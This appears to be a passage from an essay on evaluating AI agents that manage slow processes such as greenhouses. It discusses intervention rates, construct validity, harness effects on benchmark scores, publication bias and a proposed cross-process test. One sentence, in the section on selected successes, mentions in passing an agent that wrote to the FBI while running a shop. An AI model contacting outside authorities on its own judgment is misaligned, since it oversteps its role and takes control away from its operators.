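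The tasks also differ greatly from growing a crop. Most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. The results may not carry over even to ordinary work at AI companies. Naam calculates from company data that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons he expects from METR's trend are 41 and 33 times longer. These ratios are uncertain because he extrapolated the horizons from a general capability index and adjusted OpenAI's figure himself.

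For a greenhouse, it would be more useful to measure how many weeks an agent runs before someone has to intervene. If interventions occur at a constant rate, the period that an agent has a 50% chance of completing without one is:

50% intervention-free period = 0.69 ÷ interventions per week

For the dwarf tomato algorithms, with three overrides in 65 weeks, this gives about 15 weeks. With so few overrides, the true value could be anywhere from 5 weeks to more than a year. These were also specialised programs, and nobody has published enough repeated runs to calculate the same figure for a language model in charge of a real greenhouse.

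## Whether success shows general competence

Even a precise intervention rate describes only one agent running one process. Yet when an agent keeps a process going for weeks, people often conclude that it has a general ability to manage unfamiliar situations. That conclusion assumes that the agent's decisions caused the success, that those decisions came from the model and not from its harness or from experts, and that the agent would succeed again, even with a very different process.

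### What a successful run can show

Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is how that ability shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. Passing one test does not establish an ability, and a model that has the ability may still fail only because it can't reply in the required format. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a stricter definition by Harding and Sharadin, under which a model has a capability if it would succeed reliably, and not by coincidence, when it "tries" under suitable conditions.

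The strength of the evidence from one run depends on how likely an incompetent agent was to succeed too:

odds of competence after the run = odds before × (chance that a competent agent succeeds ÷ chance that an incompetent one does)

Suppose a competent agent keeps a tomato plant alive 95% of the time, and an incompetent one does so 90% of the time because the tent is sheltered. A living plant then raises the odds that the agent is competent by a factor of only 1.06. If a pump fails halfway through and the incompetent agent's chance drops to 20% while the competent agent's stays at 95%, the plant's survival raises those odds almost fivefold.

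A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it names. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined what they measured, but almost half of the definitions were contested, as any definition of general competence would be. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel with five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. The fourth level requires mastery of most areas of human cognitive work, so a successful greenhouse run can support only a much narrower claim about competence with slow processes.

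*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard checks. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and those results should be distinguishable from the results of tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If there is a general ability to run slow processes, agents that run greenhouses well should also run shops well, and not merely because they format their replies well.

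The little evidence available suggests that success at one task doesn't reliably show general competence. In *EcoGym*, GPT-5 Mini had the least successful shop of the models tested but earned the most as a freelancer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls AI capabilities "jagged", meaning that they vary widely between tasks. People who are good at one task tend to be good at others, so an employer can reasonably expect a good greenhouse manager to cope with a shop, but it is riskier to expect this of a language model.

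### The case for general competence

Claude models have looked after a tomato plant, managed an office shop and drafted routes for a Mars rover, whereas a climate computer cannot run a shop. In each case, the Claude model read text or images and replied with actions or commands, without special training for the job.

Conventional learned controllers need far more preparation. Kaushik and colleagues cite research in which training a heating and ventilation controller could take the equivalent of decades of data from a building, and the controller might not work in another building. Their wheat agent, a language model with no training for the task, harvested far more than the RL controller at the Belgian site, although the RL controller had trained on a single season elsewhere. The language model's success must therefore have come largely from abilities or knowledge it already had.

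That could simply be knowledge of wheat, which is plentiful in language models' training text. To separate learning from recall, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with unfamiliar hidden rules for *Learn2Play Bench*. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion, while hard work does not. Eleven models played each game five or ten times in a row in the same harness and could use what they learned in earlier attempts.

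The best attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 80.1 on a common scale, compared with 84.3 for the best human player. Over all attempts, Opus averaged 61.0 and that player 53.5. These results are better evidence of general ability than keeping a tomato plant healthy, because the models could not have known the rules in advance.

In the games, agents sometimes learned more slowly when the characters, objects or layout changed between attempts, even though the rules stayed the same. This effect tended to be larger for weaker models. In a game about a haunted inn, an agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests but did not plan ahead, so a later guest had nowhere safe to stay. The agent could restart that game, which a grower cannot do with a crop.

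### Processes that nearly run themselves

Some processes need so little management that success is almost guaranteed. The crew in Habdank's simulated habitat survived without an operator, and a timer and a few switches could have done most of Claude's work for Sol.

Digital benchmarks have the same problem. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026) tests models as assistants in public transport kiosks. A script that called the same three tools in a fixed order scored 77.1, while one language model, Mistral Nemo 12B, scored 56.67. In *CausalGame* (2026), setting every component to its maximum won every time in four of six scenarios of one type. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) gives the general rule that a score supports a claim about a capability only if the test cannot be passed without that capability.

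An average can hide the cases that require ability. The kiosk script scored 93.5 on routes and 52.1 on questions involving time, and the language models' advantage was mostly in cases that required a decision. A greenhouse is probably similar. Almost any controller copes with mild weather, so most of the evidence of competence comes from the few days with a heatwave or a broken pump. Evaluators should score those days separately.

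A quiet season may also be the result of good management, so evaluators still need the do-nothing baseline.

### When a simple optimiser does better

In *SlowLab*, a conventional optimiser clearly beat all three language models. This is not a serious objection to their general competence, which does not require being the best at everything, and specialists often beat generalists. The optimiser worked only because people had tuned it on hundreds of simulated crops and had already reduced the greenhouse to six set-points and a profit figure. Ding and Feng say the result does not show that language models cannot do better.

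The models were cheap, and their reasoning was restricted. DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off, and GLM could use at most 1,024 reasoning tokens per call. Stronger models might do much better. In Li and colleagues' games, the average best score in the same harness ranged from 34.0 for GPT-5 Mini to 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These differences are a reason to repeat the *SlowLab* study with stronger models, but they don't show how it would turn out.

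Part of the objection remains, because the *SlowLab* agents could fit the same type of statistical model that the optimiser used. A competent manager who is bad at numerical search would leave it to an optimiser. A general agent therefore doesn't need to beat an optimiser, but it should recognise when to use one.

### How much the harness contributes

A striking example of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The foundation that runs the benchmark published the scores at every level of reasoning effort in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

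| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. With this better memory, Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting than at the highest setting in the Standard harness.

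OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the benchmark. In July, the company had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness held its models back. At that time, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game repeatedly. Preserving its reasoning and compacting the conversation raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as suggesting that people may one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to around the time of Astra.

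ARC Prize takes both scores seriously. The Standard harness score compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. It calls Astra a major advance but does not claim Astra is AGI, partly because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike the real world.

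Comparing scores across the two harnesses overstates progress. OpenAI's launch table listed Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

The Provider Adapter let Astra keep what it had already worked out, as a human player would. Neither memory setting contains any information about the games, so Astra still had to solve them itself. The 62.7% result therefore probably understates what Astra can do, but the 99.9% result reflects the model and its memory system together. The harness in *SlowLab*, with its short notebook and six recent turns, is closer to the Standard one and may also have limited its models' performance.

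When a harness supplies expert knowledge, some of the credit for an agent's success belongs to the experts. The soybean agents' harvest is an example, because the agents did much better with context from human experts.

Smaller effects of the harness are common. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness changed how the models ranked. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another.

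Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used more than 30,000 runs on 22 benchmarks to measure how reliable benchmark rankings of AI agents are. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of model and harness combinations, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves. A successful run is therefore much better evidence about the combination than about the model alone.

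Defenders of the agents can reply that people rely on tools and manuals too. A grower without a thermometer or a weather forecast would also do badly, but that wouldn't show that the grower was incompetent. For someone who wants to use an agent, the whole system's performance matters. But the system is general only if it can move to a new process largely unchanged. If engineers have to write a new soil model, new limits and new instructions for every crop, much of the generality comes from the engineers.

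A harness doesn't have to be specialised to be useful. With Claude Opus 5, Li and colleagues got an average best score of 74.5 in OpenCode, a general coding harness, and at most 66.1 with methods designed for learning from experience.

### Selected successes

People are more likely to publish an agent's success at growing a plant than its failure. Suppose competent agents keep a plant alive in 80% of attempts and incompetent ones in 20%. One success in a run announced beforehand multiplies the odds that the agent is competent by four. But if 20 hobbyists try and publish only successes, there is a 98.8% chance of at least one success even if every agent is incompetent. The published success then raises the odds by about 1%.

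This objection applies mainly to hobby projects such as Sol, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed. It is much weaker for a preregistered study such as *SlowLab*. Companies have also published failures, including the money lost by Anthropic's office shop.

Selection can also favour failures, since an agent that writes to the FBI attracts more attention than one that sells crisps for a year without incident. Announcing the runs beforehand and publishing every result would address both biases.

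### Learning within a task and between tasks

An agent that starts without the right knowledge could still succeed if it learns quickly enough. *EdgeBench* (July 2026), a study by ByteDance's Seed research team, measured such learning on 134 digital tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games. Each of five models worked on every task in three separate 12-hour runs. The models could test their work during a run and submit it to a hidden judge for feedback.

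The average score closely followed a log-sigmoid curve, which rises in an S shape when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale:

score after t hours = ceiling ÷ (1 + (m ÷ t)^b)

Here m is the time needed to reach half of the ceiling, and b determines how steeply the curve rises. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve. The same kind of curve also fitted longer runs, but the 72-hour runs covered only 18 tasks and two models.

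The smooth curve is an average over many tasks. Scores on single tasks often stayed flat for hours and then jumped, so the formula would not predict how one greenhouse will do. The study also counted the best result so far, which can never fall. By that measure, a healthy crop that later died would keep its high score, even though the grower had lost it.

The study's best-known finding is that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. Learning speed here means the improvement in a task's score during the first two hours, measured on 18 tasks where the models made similarly weak first attempts. It rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The trend is based on a small set of tasks and very short runs, and it does not mean that the length of time an agent can run a greenhouse also doubles every three months.

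A separate experiment shows that the agents benefited from experience, not just from luck over many attempts. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1.

All of this is learning within a task. *EdgeBench* did not test whether an agent that has learned to speed up a program then learns faster in a greenhouse. *Beyond Final Scores* tested lessons from one task on others, with mixed results. Faster learning would help with a new process only if the process gives enough feedback. In one *EdgeBench* run, an agent made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and 27 of them noticeably improved its best score. At the same rate per attempt, the eight crops in a *SlowLab* year would yield roughly one improvement.

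### A test that could tell the explanations apart

A better test would have one agent run several unrelated operations, such as a greenhouse, a water-recycling system, a shop and an irrigated field. The model, harness and general instructions would stay the same, and only the goal and the descriptions of the sensors and tools would differ. Each operation would have hidden properties, some of them contrary to textbook descriptions, so that the agent could not rely on memorised advice. Evaluators would also inject faults at the same times for every method they compare.

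They would then repeat the runs with the same harness but with simple rules in place of the model. The difference between the two sets of runs measures what the model contributes:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The rules do as well as the model everywhere | The processes are easy, or the harness does most of the work |
| The model does better in only one process | It has useful knowledge of that process |
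| The model does better until something breaks | It is good at routine management |
| The model does better in every process, including after faults | It has a general ability to manage slow processes |

Testing with a second harness would show whether the result depends on the first. The study by Hardy and colleagues supports adding this kind of variety. They project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from 0.44 to 0.75. Adding any number of similar tasks without new harnesses would raise a benchmark's reliability by at most about 0.1.

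The test would be affordable in simulation. Testing a strong model on four processes, with 20 hidden sites for each and two harnesses, would take 160 runs. If each run cost a hundred times as much as a *SlowLab* campaign, the total would be about $800 to $1,300, not counting the work of building the simulators.

Every method should run on the same sites. Ding and Feng acknowledge that they did not do this when they tested how well each method read the others' records, so they could not compare the quality of the evidence each method had collected. Evaluators could also switch from the model to the rules halfway through some runs to see whether the model's early decisions had left the process in a better state.

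At least one of the processes should be real rather than simulated, because evaluators can inject only the faults they think of. At Biosphere 2, for example, nobody had anticipated that the concrete would absorb carbon dioxide. A rule-based controller should run a second copy of the equipment for comparison.
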